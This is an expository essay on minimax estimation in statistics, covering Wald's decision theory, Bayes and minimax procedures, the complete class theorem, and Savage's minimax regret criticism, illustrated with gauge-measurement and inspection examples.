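# Minimax Estimation under Model Uncertainty: Wald, Huber and the Worst-Case Expectation

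## Estimation, expected loss and uncertainty about the model

In minimax estimation, the statistician chooses, from the available procedures, the one whose largest expected loss over a stated set of probability distributions is as small as possible. Abraham Wald made this a general principle of statistics between 1939 and 1950. From 1964, Peter Huber applied it to a common practical problem, estimation with a model that is only approximately right. Later criteria in economics, control engineering and optimization have much the same form, and how much of them was already present in Wald's and Huber's work is debatable.

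### One length, five readings

A laboratory wants to know the length of a steel end gauge that is nominally 50 mm long. A technician measures the difference in length between the gauge and a reference standard five times. The readings differ by several nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and form a sample of size n = 5.

A probability distribution describes the scatter by giving the probability that a reading falls in any given range of values. Statisticians usually treat the readings as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A parametric model restricts that distribution to a family whose members differ only in a few numbers, the parameters. The most common choice is the normal family of bell curves, with centre θ and standard deviation σ. An estimator is a rule, chosen before the data arrive, that turns any possible sample into an estimate. The sample mean and the sample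 median (the middle reading in order of size) are both estimators. A rule that always reports 50 mm is also an estimator, and it creates a real difficulty for the theory even though it ignores the data.

Estimates vary from sample to sample. The bias of an estimator T is E(T) − θ, its average error over repeated samples. Its variance is E[(T − E(T))²], its scatter around its own average. If single readings have variance σ², the mean of n independent readings has variance σ²/n. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, works through a case of this kind with illustrative numbers. One comparison has a standard deviation of 13 nm, so the mean of five has a standard deviation of 13/√5, or 5.8 nm. The reference standard has its own uncertainty of 25 nm, which averaging does not reduce. Suppose the certificate overstates the standard's length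 by 25 nm. Then the technician's result is 25 nm too long on average, and 500 readings would cut the scatter to 0.6 nm but leave the bias unchanged.

To weigh scatter against bias one needs a loss function, a number for how bad an estimate is when a given distribution is the true one. Squared error is the standard choice, largely because it is easy to work with. Balakrishnan (2019), in *Intermediate Statistics*, also lists absolute error and a loss that is 0 within some tolerance and 1 beyond it, which might suit a laboratory that only passes or rejects gauges. The risk of an estimator is its expected loss under one given distribution P:

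R(P, T) = E_P[ L(P, T(X₁, …, Xₙ)) ].

Under squared error, the risk equals the variance plus the squared bias. For the gauge with the faulty certificate, the risk is 34 + 625 = 659 nm², nearly all of it from the bias.

Exact variances are hard to calculate for almost every estimator except the mean, so much of the theory works with large samples. For many estimators T of a parameter θ, the distribution of √n(T − θ) approaches a normal distribution as the sample size n grows. The variance of that normal distribution is called the asymptotic variance, and dividing it by n approximates the variance of T. For the median of readings with symmetric errors, the asymptotic variance is 1/(4f(0)²), where f is the density of the errors, so the median is more precise when the errors are more concentrated near zero.

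The asymptotic approximation can be decent in quite small samples. With standard normal errors, the asymptotic variance is 1 for the mean and π/2, about 1.57, for the median, a ratio of 0.64. A simulation in *Asymptotics of estimators*, with 10,000 samples of 20 observations each, gave mean squared errors of 0.0507 for the mean and 0.0735 for the median, a ratio of 0.69.

### No estimator is best everywhere

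An estimator's risk depends on the unknown distribution, so one estimator can have lower risk than another under some distributions and higher risk under others. In Balakrishnan's example, X is a single reading from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. One estimator reports X, and the other ignores the data and reports 3. Under squared error, the risk of X is 1 for every θ, and the risk of the constant guess is (3 − θ)². The guess is therefore better when θ is between 2 and 4, and its risk is zero at θ = 3, but its risk rises to 49 at θ = 10.

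A constant guess has zero risk when θ equals that guess, so an estimator that was best for every θ would need zero risk everywhere. No such estimator exists in any problem of interest. *Statistical Decision Theory (Part I)* (Zhang, 2020) describes one remedy, which is to exclude rules that favour particular values, for instance by admitting only unbiased ones. With normal readings, the sample mean is then the best remaining estimator for every θ. But when the sample comes from a finite population, Godambe showed in 1955 that for a broad class of sampling designs no unbiased linear estimator has the smallest variance for all populations. *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes* (2026) starts from this result. Requiring unbiasedness also excludes good estimators, since accepting a little bias can greatly reduce variance. *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*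 (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) dropped the requirement and compared estimators by their risk functions alone.

Whether the mean or the median has the smaller variance can also change, in this case with the shape of the error distribution. Both are unbiased when the errors are symmetric and the mean exists. Jordan and Mania (2014), in *Asymptotic Relative Efficiency*, compare them under normal errors and under double-exponential errors, whose density ½e^(−|x|) has a sharp peak and heavier tails. In the double-exponential case the asymptotic variance is 2 for the mean and 1 for the median. A technician with five readings cannot tell which distribution applies. For the same precision, the median needs about 57 percent more readings than the mean if the errors are normal, and the mean needs twice as many as the median if they are double-exponential.

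### Averaging the risk, or taking its maximum

To rank estimators whose risk functions cross, a statistician has to reduce each function to a single number. One standard way is to average the risk, using weights from a prior distribution π that expresses which parameter values the statistician considers probable before seeing the data. An estimator that minimizes this average, ∫R(θ, T)π(θ)dθ, is a Bayes procedure. The other is to take the largest risk, sup R(θ, T), over all allowed values of θ. An estimator that minimizes this maximum is a minimax procedure. Under conditions that Wald studied, a minimax procedure is also the Bayes procedure for a particularly unfavourable prior.

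They can still rank the same pair of estimators in opposite orders. Suppose the laboratory inspects n gauges, Y of them fail, and it wants the long-run failure rate p. The obvious estimator is Y/n, with risk p(1 − p)/n. Another is

(Y + √n/2) / (n + √n),

which pulls the estimate towards one half and has the same risk, n/(4(n + √n)²), for every p. With n = 100 the largest risk of Y/n is 0.00250, at p = ½, against a constant 0.00207 for its rival. By the maximum, the rival wins. Averaged over a uniform prior, which treats all values of p alike, the risk of Y/n is 1/(6n), or 0.00167, and now Y/n wins. Zhang notes that this reversal holds from n = 20 upwards.

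Balakrishnan and Zhang both remark that many people prefer Y/n here, since for large n it is worse only in a small region around one half. At n = 100 that region is not small, running from about 0.29 to 0.71, but at n = 10,000 it has shrunk to between 0.43 and 0.57. The size of the differences arguably matters more. If 2 percent of the gauges fail and n = 100, the minimax estimator has more than ten times the risk of Y/n, whereas at p = ½ its risk is about a sixth lower. A laboratory that knows its failure rate is low should not use the minimax estimator. It could include that knowledge through a prior, or by excluding high values of p from the maximum.

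### Doubt about a parameter and doubt about the model

In the failure-rate problem the only unknown is p, and for independent inspections the model is hard to fault. The normal model for the gauge readings is easier to doubt. If the errors are normal, enough readings will determine θ and σ as closely as anyone likes. But if the technician occasionally misreads a digit, no normal curve is correct, and more readings only lead to the best-fitting one. The readings may not even be independent in JCGM's example, because the temperature of the test bed cycles by half a degree either way and nobody recorded it at each reading.

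Decision theorists call these two kinds of doubt ambiguity and misspecification. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) uses "ambiguity" for cases where the decision maker trusts that one of a set of distributions is correct but does not know which, and "misspecification" for cases where the truth may lie outside the set. (Economists in this literature use "risk" for uncertainty under a single known distribution, not for expected loss.) Wald's theory deals with ambiguity. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) points out that formal decision problems in Wald's tradition often assume that the correct model is among those posited, and questions that assumption because every model is a simplification.

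*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing in one period financial markets* (2021) concedes that the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification "may appear artificial", and this is partly right. A statistician who distrusts the normal family can replace it with a larger set that contains every distribution close to a normal one. The set then includes distributions that allow for an occasional misreading, so what was misspecification becomes ambiguity. Huber's theory takes this approach, using sets of contaminated distributions in which a small fraction of the readings may come from any distribution. But any such enlargement has to stop somewhere, and the true distribution may still lie outside the set.

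Once the set of distributions contains more than a parametric family, the risk must be a function of the whole distribution. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) uses the current form of the framework, which takes a class 𝒫 of distributions and a quantity θ(P) to estimate, and ranks estimators by the supremum of their risk over all P in 𝒫.

### The worst outcome and the worst expectation

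"Worst case" can mean the worst outcome or the worst expectation. Suppose a bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and the chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst outcome is 0, and the worst expectation is 40, the average payment if the chance of heads is 0.4. Someone who ranks options by their worst outcome would give up the bet for a certain payment of 1, while someone who ranks them by their worst expectation would keep it unless the certain payment exceeded 40. Learning that the chance of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51 would raise the worst expectation to 49 but leave the worst outcome at 0.

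Minimax estimation minimizes the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. It assumes the worst distribution in the set but averages over the samples that distribution produces. Using the worst sample instead would be useless for the gauge. A normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size, so the worst possible squared error of the sample mean is infinite however many readings are taken, while its expected squared error is only σ²/n. The common complaint that a worst-case criterion means planning for every conceivable disaster is fair when the criterion is the worst outcome, but it applies to the worst expectation only if the set of distributions is too large.

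### Everything depends on the set

Whether the sample mean has a finite maximum risk depends on how large the set of distributions is. If the set contains all distributions with variance at most M, the maximum squared-error risk of the sample mean is M/n, and *Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) shows that no estimator has a smaller maximum. The sample mean is minimax whatever M is, so M affects the guarantee but not the procedure. If the variance only has to be finite, the sample mean still has finite risk under each distribution, but these risks have no upper bound.

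Every other estimator also has infinite maximum risk. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) shows why with two distributions that both produce the value −A with probability 0.999, where A is a large positive number. In the first, the remaining 0.001 of probability is placed far enough to the right to make the mean 0. In the second, it is placed symmetrically around −A, so the mean is −A. Both distributions have finite variance. Under either one, five readings will all equal −A about 99.5 percent of the time. When they do, the estimate is at least A/2 away from one of the two means, so under one of the distributions the risk is at least 0.995 × A²/4. This bound grows without limit as A increases.

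Hodges and Lehmann therefore restricted the set of distributions. *Minimax Estimation of a Variance* (Ferguson and Kuo, 1994) recounts the two restrictions they considered. If the variance is bounded, the sample mean is minimax. If the range is bounded, say with readings between 0 and 1, the minimax estimator instead pulls the sample mean towards one half, using the same formula as in the inspection of the gauges. Two reasonable ways of excluding wild distributions therefore lead to different procedures for the same data.

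Hoeffding (1956), in *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions*, explained that assuming a broader set of distributions is safer, but a narrower set may allow a smaller risk. Sometimes the difference is small. Estimating the variance of a normal distribution takes just one more observation for the same risk when the mean is unknown than when it is known. But the minimax risk generally rises as the assumptions weaken, and it may reach a point where no use of the data improves on ignoring them. Ferguson and Kuo give the example of estimating a variance, under squared error, knowing only that it is at most 1. A distribution that yields 0 except for very rare, very large values can have variance 1, yet its samples will nearly always consist of zeros, like those of a distribution with zero variance. Always estimating ½ has a risk of at most ¼, and no estimator can guarantee less at any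 sample size.

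## Wald's decision theory, 1939 to 1950

Abraham Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna and turned to statistics around 1938, the year he emigrated to the United States. According to Schneeweiss's *Abraham Wald* (2005), the paper Wald published in 1939 on estimation and testing contains all the main concepts of decision theory, though not always under their present names. The war interrupted this work. Wald set out the full theory in *Statistical decision functions* (1950) and died in a plane crash the same year. The book is difficult, and the easiest introduction to the theory is *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (1942), which contains four lectures he gave at the University of Notre Dame in February 1941.

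### What the older theories left out

When Wald began, statisticians had one theory for estimation and another for testing. Ronald Fisher recommended the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that gives the observed sample the highest probability density, because under fairly mild conditions it has the smallest asymptotic variance. For testing, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fixed the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, say at 5 percent, and looked for the test least likely to accept a false one.

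Neyman later traced the progress of the 1930s to the observation that a decision based on random data is itself random. A statistician can therefore calculate how often a rule will lead to error without assuming any prior distribution. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, treats Wald's work as the culmination of that programme.

As with estimators, there is seldom one test that is best in all circumstances. For example, n readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 can be used to test whether its mean is zero. One test rejects this hypothesis when the sample mean is above 1.64/√n, and another when the sample mean is more than 1.96/√n from zero in either direction. Both reject the hypothesis 5 percent of the time when it is true, but the one-sided test is better at detecting positive means and the two-sided test is better at detecting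 negative ones. Neyman and Pearson responded by adding requirements, such as that a test should not reject a true hypothesis more often than a nearby false one.

Wald went through these refinements, and in his last lecture he made the more basic complaint that the existing theories covered only testing and estimation and assumed that a few parameters determine the distribution.

Many practical questions are of neither kind. A manufacturer who has to keep the quality of a product between two limits wants to know whether it is too low, acceptable or too high. A statistician who rejects the hypothesis that ten means are all zero usually wants to know which of them differ from zero, a question with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers. The manufacturer could estimate the quality and report whichever answer the estimate falls under. Wald replied that this gives an answer, but by no means the best one.

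The restriction to parameters was just as serious. Someone who tests whether two quantities are independent may know nothing about their joint distribution, and no finite list of parameters describes all the possible distributions. Harold Hotelling and Margaret Pabst had already addressed this problem with rank correlation, but no general theory covered it.

### Procedures, losses and risk

Wald's construction starts with a class Ω of distributions that contains the true distribution F. Ω may be a parametric family or a class as large as all continuous distributions. The statistician then lists the possible decisions. In the lectures, each decision amounts to accepting that F belongs to a particular part of Ω. A test has two such parts, the manufacturer's problem has three, and in estimation each distribution is its own part. A statistical decision function, or procedure, assigns one of these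 decisions to every possible sample.

Next is the loss function, which Wald called the weight function. L(F, d) is zero if decision d is correct when F is the true distribution, and positive otherwise. Wald wrote that its form depends on the purpose of the investigation and is not a mathematical or statistical question. In industrial production, the loss can often be a sum of money. Wald then studied the risk R(F, T) of a procedure T as a function of F over all of Ω.

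In Wald's theory the losses determine the significance level, which Neyman and Pearson left to a convention such as 5 percent. Suppose X is a single reading from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean is either −1 or +1, a case that Neyman also uses. The most powerful tests all choose +1 when X is above some cut-off. If the two errors carry equal losses, a cut-off of 0 minimizes the largest risk, and each error has probability 0.159. If the loss from wrongly choosing +1 is ten times the loss from wrongly choosing −1, the cut-off moves to about 0.75, and the two error probabilities become 0.040 and 0.401. Wald noted more generally that whenever a uniformly most powerful test of a simple hypothesis exists at every level, his theory agrees with Neyman and Pearson's by picking one of those tests, and the loss function affects only the level.

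By 1950, Wald had also made sampling part of the decision. In *Book Reviews*, Robbins (1951) explains that a procedure in Wald's 1950 book includes a rule for how to sample as well as what to conclude. The risk therefore includes the expected cost of the observations.

### From admissible procedures to the "best" one

One procedure is uniformly better than another if its risk is no larger under every F in Ω and smaller under at least one. A procedure is admissible if no uniformly better one exists. Wald's first principle was to use only admissible procedures, and he thought hardly anyone could argue against it.

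Admissibility does not rule out every poor estimator. Always estimating a normal mean as 3, whatever the data, is admissible under squared error, because only a rule that also always reports 3 can match its zero risk at θ = 3.

To choose among admissible procedures, Wald first considered a prior. He thought it very reasonable to minimize the weighted average of the risk if the statistician could express confidence in the various members of Ω as a set of weights. But he did not build the theory on priors, for two reasons. When he discussed confidence intervals, he took a prior to be a real probability distribution of the unknown quantity, and observed that such a distribution seldom exists and usually has an unknown shape when it does. (Neyman gives an exception from genetics, where Mendel's laws supply the probability that a plant with a dominant trait is a hybrid, but calls the case rather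 special.) In the last lecture, Wald took a prior to be a degree of belief, and doubted that anyone could "meaningfully" construct a function to express it.

Wald therefore defined the "best" procedure, the minimax procedure, as the one that minimizes sup R(F, T), the least upper bound of the risk over all F in Ω. His main argument was that, under restrictive conditions, the risk of such a procedure is the same for every F in Ω, so the statistician can state the expected loss exactly without knowing F. He compared this to a confidence interval, which covers the true value with the same probability, say 95 percent, whatever that value is. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the interval has a constant risk of 0.05.

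This is not a strong argument. An upper bound on the risk is useful even when the actual risk is lower, and a lower risk is not a defect in a procedure. Doubts about priors also give no reason to prefer the maximum to some other summary of the risk function. Wald himself described the definition of "best" as to some extent arbitrary, and suggested that procedures that minimize an average of the risk might also deserve study.

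### The game against Nature

Minimizing the largest risk has an exact counterpart in game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. Here the statistician chooses a procedure T, a fictitious opponent called Nature chooses F, and R(F, T) is the amount the statistician loses to Nature. The minimax procedure minimizes the most the statistician can lose. Nobody supposes that Nature wants to win, and critics in the 1950s called it too pessimistic to act as if it did.

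A small example illustrates most of the theory. Suppose a machine makes gauges, of which 20 percent fail inspection if the machine is in order and 60 percent fail if it is out of order. An inspector tests one gauge and must then declare whether the machine is in order. A wrong declaration carries a loss of 1.

| Procedure | Risk if in order | Risk if out of order | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
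| Always declare "in order" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always declare "out of order" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Declare "out of order" only if the gauge fails | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Declare "out of order" only if the gauge passes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Declare "out of order" if the gauge fails, or if it passes and a die shows six | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Rolling the die lowers the largest risk from 0.4 to 1/3. Game theorists call such a randomized choice a mixed strategy. Nature can also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over Ω, that is, a prior.

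Suppose Nature puts the machine in order with probability 1/3. Following the gauge has an average risk of (1/3)(0.2) + (2/3)(0.4) = 1/3. Always declaring "out of order" also has an average risk of 1/3, and the other two rules that don't use a die have 2/3. Randomizing among these rules cannot bring the average below 1/3. Under any other prior, the inspector can achieve a lower average risk. For example, if the machine were in order with probability 1/2, following the gauge would have an average risk of 0.3. The prior with weights 1/3 and 2/3 is therefore least favourable, and it forms a saddle point with the die procedure, since neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

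Kempthorne derives the general relation by asking who moves first. If Nature has to announce a prior π and the statistician answers with the Bayes procedure, the most that Nature can secure is

sup over π of inf over T of ∫ R(F, T) dπ(F),

the lower value of the game. If the statistician has to commit to T first, the order of sup and inf is reversed and the result is the upper value. It never hurts to move second, so the lower value cannot exceed the upper. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that the two are equal when both players have finitely many strategies to randomize over. The equality matters for calculation as well. Lyapunov, in *Statistical game*, points out that it is often easier to find the maximin than the minimax. In practice this means looking for the worst prior and then working out its Bayes procedure.

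According to *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008), opinions differ on whether Wald's minimax principle of 1939 depended on von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. Schneeweiss accepts that the 1944 book on games by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern influenced the final shape of Wald's theory, but stresses that Wald had published the main ideas five years earlier. Wald later devoted a paper to the minimax criterion, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945).

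### When a minimax procedure exists

In most estimation problems the players have infinitely many strategies, and a minimax procedure may not exist. For example, if the decision can be any positive number and the loss equals that number, no decision is best because there is always a smaller one. Much of Wald's work in the 1940s went into finding conditions that exclude such cases.

Schneeweiss reports one of the results, which applies when the loss is bounded. The distance between two decisions is defined as the largest difference between their losses under any F. If the set of decisions is compact under this distance, a minimax procedure exists and every prior has a Bayes procedure. The minimax procedure is also Bayes for the least favourable prior, if there is one. Compactness means, roughly, that for any chosen tolerance, a finite number of decisions comes within that tolerance of all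 the others, and that limits of decisions are also available as decisions. The condition holds for estimating a failure rate between 0 and 1 under squared error, but not for estimating a mean that could be any real number, where squared error is unbounded.

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that minimax procedures exist under much weaker conditions than in his earlier work, which had required Ω to be compact. Even the normal distributions with variance 1 fail that requirement if their means can be any real number. Wald conceded that an investigator can often put limits on the mean, but he thought it highly desirable for the theory not to depend on them. For discrete data, he dropped the compactness requirement. For continuous data, he replaced it with separability, which most standard problems satisfy. Separability means that some countable collection of distributions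 comes arbitrarily close to every member of Ω.

Wald also stopped assuming that the loss changes continuously with F. That assumption excludes the simplest loss function, which is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. In a test of whether a mean is exactly zero, for example, the loss from accepting the hypothesis is 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if the mean is 0.000001.

A minimax procedure can exist even when no prior is least favourable. For n normal readings with known variance σ², take a normal prior for the mean, with variance k. The smallest average risk under squared error is then

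1 / (n/σ² + 1/k).

With n = 5 and σ = 1, this is 0.167 for k = 1, 0.196 for k = 10 and 0.1996 for k = 100. As the prior spreads out, the lowest possible average risk approaches 0.2. The sample mean has a risk of exactly 0.2 for every θ. Any other estimator's largest risk is at least its average risk under each of these priors, so it cannot be below 0.2, and the sample mean is minimax.

Kempthorne uses the same argument to show that the sample mean is minimax over all distributions with variance at most M. That class contains the normal distributions with variance M, and no estimator has a worst-case risk below M/n even over those. Enlarging the set from normal distributions to all distributions with the same bound on the variance therefore does not increase the minimax risk.

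### The complete class theorem

Robbins suspected that minimax procedures would be of little interest to statisticians. For readers who shared that view, he thought, the main attraction of the 1950 book would be a theorem about Bayes procedures. Under very general conditions, Wald proved that for any procedure T there is a procedure T*, Bayes for some prior, such that

R(F, T*) ≤ R(F, T) for every F in Ω.

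A class of procedures with this property is essentially complete. Nobody loses anything by ignoring the procedures outside it.

When Ω is finite, the reason is geometric. In the inspector's problem, each procedure can be plotted as a point (R₁, R₂), where R₁ is its risk if the machine is in order and R₂ is its risk if the machine is out of order. Randomizing between two procedures gives the points on the line segment between them, so the available points fill a convex region. An admissible procedure must lie on the lower left edge of this region, because from any other point it is possible to reduce one risk without increasing the other.

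At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The line has the equation aR₁ + bR₂ = constant, with a and b non-negative. Scaled to sum to 1, a and b form a prior, and the procedure at the point of contact has the smallest average risk under that prior. Every admissible procedure is therefore Bayes for some prior. The edge in the example runs from (0, 1) through (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0). The die procedure, at (1/3, 1/3), lies on the second segment, where a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, the same weights as in the least favourable prior. The perverse rule that declares "out of order" only if the gauge passes, at (0.8, 0.6), is not on the edge, and rolling the die has lower risk in both states.

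With more distributions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Infinite classes are much harder to handle, and for them one may have to include limits of Bayes procedures. The sample mean of normal readings is such a limit, since it is admissible but not Bayes for any proper prior.

The theorem makes Bayes procedures central even for a statistician who has no prior or thinks the idea meaningless. They can use priors just to generate good candidate procedures, then compare the candidates by their risk functions, which are correct whether or not anyone believes the priors.

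The theorem brought Wald closer to the Bayesians than his doubts about priors would suggest. In the finite case, anyone who uses an admissible procedure acts as a person with some prior would. It is fair to ask whether that prior is plausible. A follower of Wald can correctly answer that the guarantee on the largest risk does not depend on the prior, but this does not explain why the guarantee is worth more than lower risk in the cases that seem likely.

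The theorem does not determine which procedure to use. As Robbins remarked, even the smallest essentially complete class is usually too large to give to an experimenter, and some further principle is needed to narrow it. Wald continued to work on such classes with his former student Jacob Wolfowitz. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951), which they wrote together, deals with finitely many distributions and decisions.

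### Constant risk and the estimate of a proportion

Constant risk may be a weak reason for adopting the minimax criterion, but it is a very convenient way of finding minimax procedures. Suppose T is Bayes for a prior π and has the same risk c under every F. Then for any rival T′,

sup R(F, T′) ≥ ∫ R(F, T′) dπ ≥ ∫ R(F, T) dπ = c.

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average, and the second because T has the smallest average risk under π. Therefore no rival has a largest risk below c, so T is minimax. Peterson (1952), in *Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates*, states this result as a corollary of a slightly more general theorem. The prior π is also least favourable, because using T keeps the average risk at or below c under any other prior.

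Wald's 1950 book includes the estimation of a proportion p from the number X of failures among n items. The minimax estimate pulls X/n towards one half, and the proof shows where the amount of pulling comes from. Take a prior with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(a−1), a beta distribution that is symmetric around one half. Under squared error, the Bayes estimate is

(X + a) / (n + 2a).

This is the ordinary proportion after adding 2a imaginary items, half of which failed. Its variance is np(1 − p)/(n + 2a)² and its bias is a(1 − 2p)/(n + 2a), so its risk is

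[a² + (n − 4a²) p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)².

The terms in p cancel when a = √n/2. This choice gives the constant-risk estimate from the inspection of the gauges, (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), which is minimax by the argument above.

For n = 100, the estimate adds ten imaginary items, five of them failures. A laboratory that found two failures in a hundred items would report a failure rate of 6.4 percent instead of 2 percent.

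The least favourable prior makes this behaviour easier to understand. Its standard deviation around one half is 0.15 when n = 100 and only 0.05 when n = 10,000. The prior depends on how many items the laboratory plans to inspect, which should not affect anyone's opinion about the items. It therefore makes no sense as a description of belief, and its only role is to show that no estimate can have a smaller maximum risk than the minimax estimate.

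Kempthorne instead divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that an error of a given size counts for more when p is near 0 or 1. Under this loss, X/n has constant risk 1/n and is Bayes for the uniform prior, so it is minimax. Wald had left the choice of loss function to depend on the purposes of the investigation, and in this problem that choice determines whether the minimax estimate is pulled towards one half. A laboratory that cares about relative accuracy for rare failures can therefore justify using the ordinary proportion on minimax grounds.

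### A mean between −1 and 1

Wald's restrictive conditions guarantee that a minimax estimator has constant risk, but without them the risk can vary even in quite simple problems. The proof that a Bayes estimator with constant risk is minimax still works with a small change. Kempthorne shows that T is minimax if it is Bayes for a prior that puts all its weight on distributions where the risk of T is largest. The average risk of T under that prior then equals its maximum risk, which is all the chain of inequalities requires.

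Let X be a single reading from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean θ lies somewhere between −1 and 1. Consider the prior that gives probability ½ to each endpoint. Once X = x has come in, the odds in favour of +1 over −1 are e^(2x) to 1. Under squared error, the Bayes estimate is the mean of the two endpoints weighted by these odds,

(e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) = tanh x.

The estimate tanh x lies between −1 and 1. By numerical integration, its risk is about 0.45 at θ = ±1 and about 0.39 at θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. The risk is largest at the endpoints, where the prior has all its weight, so tanh x is minimax even though its risk varies with θ.

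In the same problem, the unmodified reading X has a constant risk of 1, more than twice the risk of tanh X at every θ, so constant risk alone does not make an estimate good. X/2 is a stronger competitor, with risk (1 + θ²)/4. Its largest risk is 0.5, a little above the minimax value of 0.45, but at θ = 0 its risk is only 0.25, compared with 0.39 for tanh X. As with the proportion, the minimax estimate has a slightly lower maximum risk but a considerably higher risk in the middle of the range. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the statistician expects θ to be, and the minimax criterion uses such expectations only through the limits of the interval.

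Those limits must be correct because the solution is sensitive to them. If the interval extends much beyond ±1.05, the corresponding two-point prior no longer gives a minimax estimate, and the least favourable prior must also put weight inside the interval. Without any limits, the minimax estimate is X.

Constant risk is more natural when θ can be any real number and shifts the whole distribution. Peterson considers estimators that move by the same amount as the data, so that adding 5 nm to every reading adds 5 nm to the estimate. The sample mean and the median do this. If the loss depends only on the difference between the estimate and θ, substituting uᵢ = xᵢ − θ removes θ from the risk, which is therefore constant in θ for any fixed shape of the error distribution. Nature can then change the risk only by choosing the shape of the errors, which is the game Huber analysed in 1964.

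## Objections and compromises of the 1950s

Leonard Savage of the University of Chicago reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and made a complaint that critics of the minimax criterion still repeat. In a passage that Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage called the criterion "ultra-pessimistic" and wrote that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would affect the behaviour of someone who followed it. The alternatives proposed over the next few years either minimized the maximum of a different quantity or reintroduced prior probabilities to a limited extent.

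### A criterion that can ignore the data

Suppose someone must choose between two acts, a and b, without knowing which of two states of the world is the true one.

| Act | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| b | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |

The minimax choice is a, although b is far better in state 2 and hardly worse in state 1. Suppose a test indicates the true state 90 percent of the time. If a procedure leads to b with probability u when state 1 is true, its risk in state 1 is 10 + 0.1u. Always choosing a keeps the risk at or below 10, so every procedure with u above zero has a larger maximum risk. Because the test sometimes errs in state 1, a follower of the criterion has to choose a even when the test points to state 2, and the same would be true if the test were right 99.9 percent of the time. Only a result that could never occur in state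 1 would make b acceptable.

Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), gives an example with the same structure. The owner of a ladder suspects that it is defective. Buying a new one loses 1 unit of utility, falling from a defective ladder loses 10, and using a sound ladder gains 1. The minimax owner throws the ladder away even if tests suggest that it is sound.

In Manski's example, the standard treatment cures half of all patients, and ten patients in a trial receive a new treatment whose cure rate could be anything. One cautious rule is to adopt the new treatment only if all ten recover. If the new treatment is worse, this rule lowers the expected cure rate by less than 0.00002, and if it is better, the gain can approach one half. By the minimax criterion, the rule is still worse than never adopting the new treatment, which guarantees a cure rate of one half.

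In all these examples, there is a state in which even the best act does badly. Wald's definition of loss rules this out, since a correct decision has zero loss. Because of this definition, Savage had assumed that Wald shared his view, until Wald told him otherwise. The charge of ignoring data is therefore weak against minimax estimation under squared error, but serious for a general theory of decisions.

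### Regret in place of loss

Savage proposed subtracting from each loss the smallest loss that any available act gives in the same state. Most authors call the difference regret, though Savage disliked the emotional sound of the word. Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans with the idea, in 1948. In the example, the regrets of a are 0 and 5, and those of b are 0.1 and 0. Without data, b has the smaller maximum regret. Choosing b with probability 0.98 and a otherwise lowers the maximum from 0.1 to 0.098.

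The minimax regret procedure does use the test. If the test is 90 percent accurate, the procedure selects b whenever the test indicates state 2, and selects a with probability 0.17 when it indicates state 1. The largest expected regret is then 0.085. If the test is 99 percent accurate, that probability rises to 0.67 and the largest expected regret falls to 0.034. In the medical trial, the minimax regret rule is close to the obvious rule of adopting the new treatment if it cured more than half of the ten patients.

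Savage credits Hodges and Lehmann with an example that connects the two criteria to the estimation of a proportion. Someone sees n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is p, and must announce a number t as a forecast of the next toss. The fine is (1 − t)² after heads and t² after tails, so the expected fine is

(t − p)² + p(1 − p).

Always announcing one half gives an expected loss of exactly ¼ for every p. No procedure can have a smaller expected loss at p = ½, so the minimax forecaster ignores the tosses. But every forecast's expected loss includes the unavoidable term p(1 − p), and subtracting it leaves the ordinary squared error in estimating p. The minimax regret forecast is therefore the same as the minimax estimate of a proportion in the gauge inspection example, so it uses the tosses.

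Regret does not remove the difficulty completely. Parmigiani pointed out in 1992 that someone using minimax regret will sometimes refuse to pay anything for a relevant experiment. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replied that the same can happen to a Bayesian, and that there is always some possible experiment that a user of minimax regret would pay for. Under the original criterion, by contrast, there are problems in which no experiment has any value. Sadler's reply seems fair, but minimax regret can also lead people to ignore data in practical cases. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) cites a result of Stoye about patients who differ in a continuous characteristic such as age. If the planner uses minimax regret and assumes nothing about how the effect of treatment varies with that characteristic, the planner will ignore the trial entirely.

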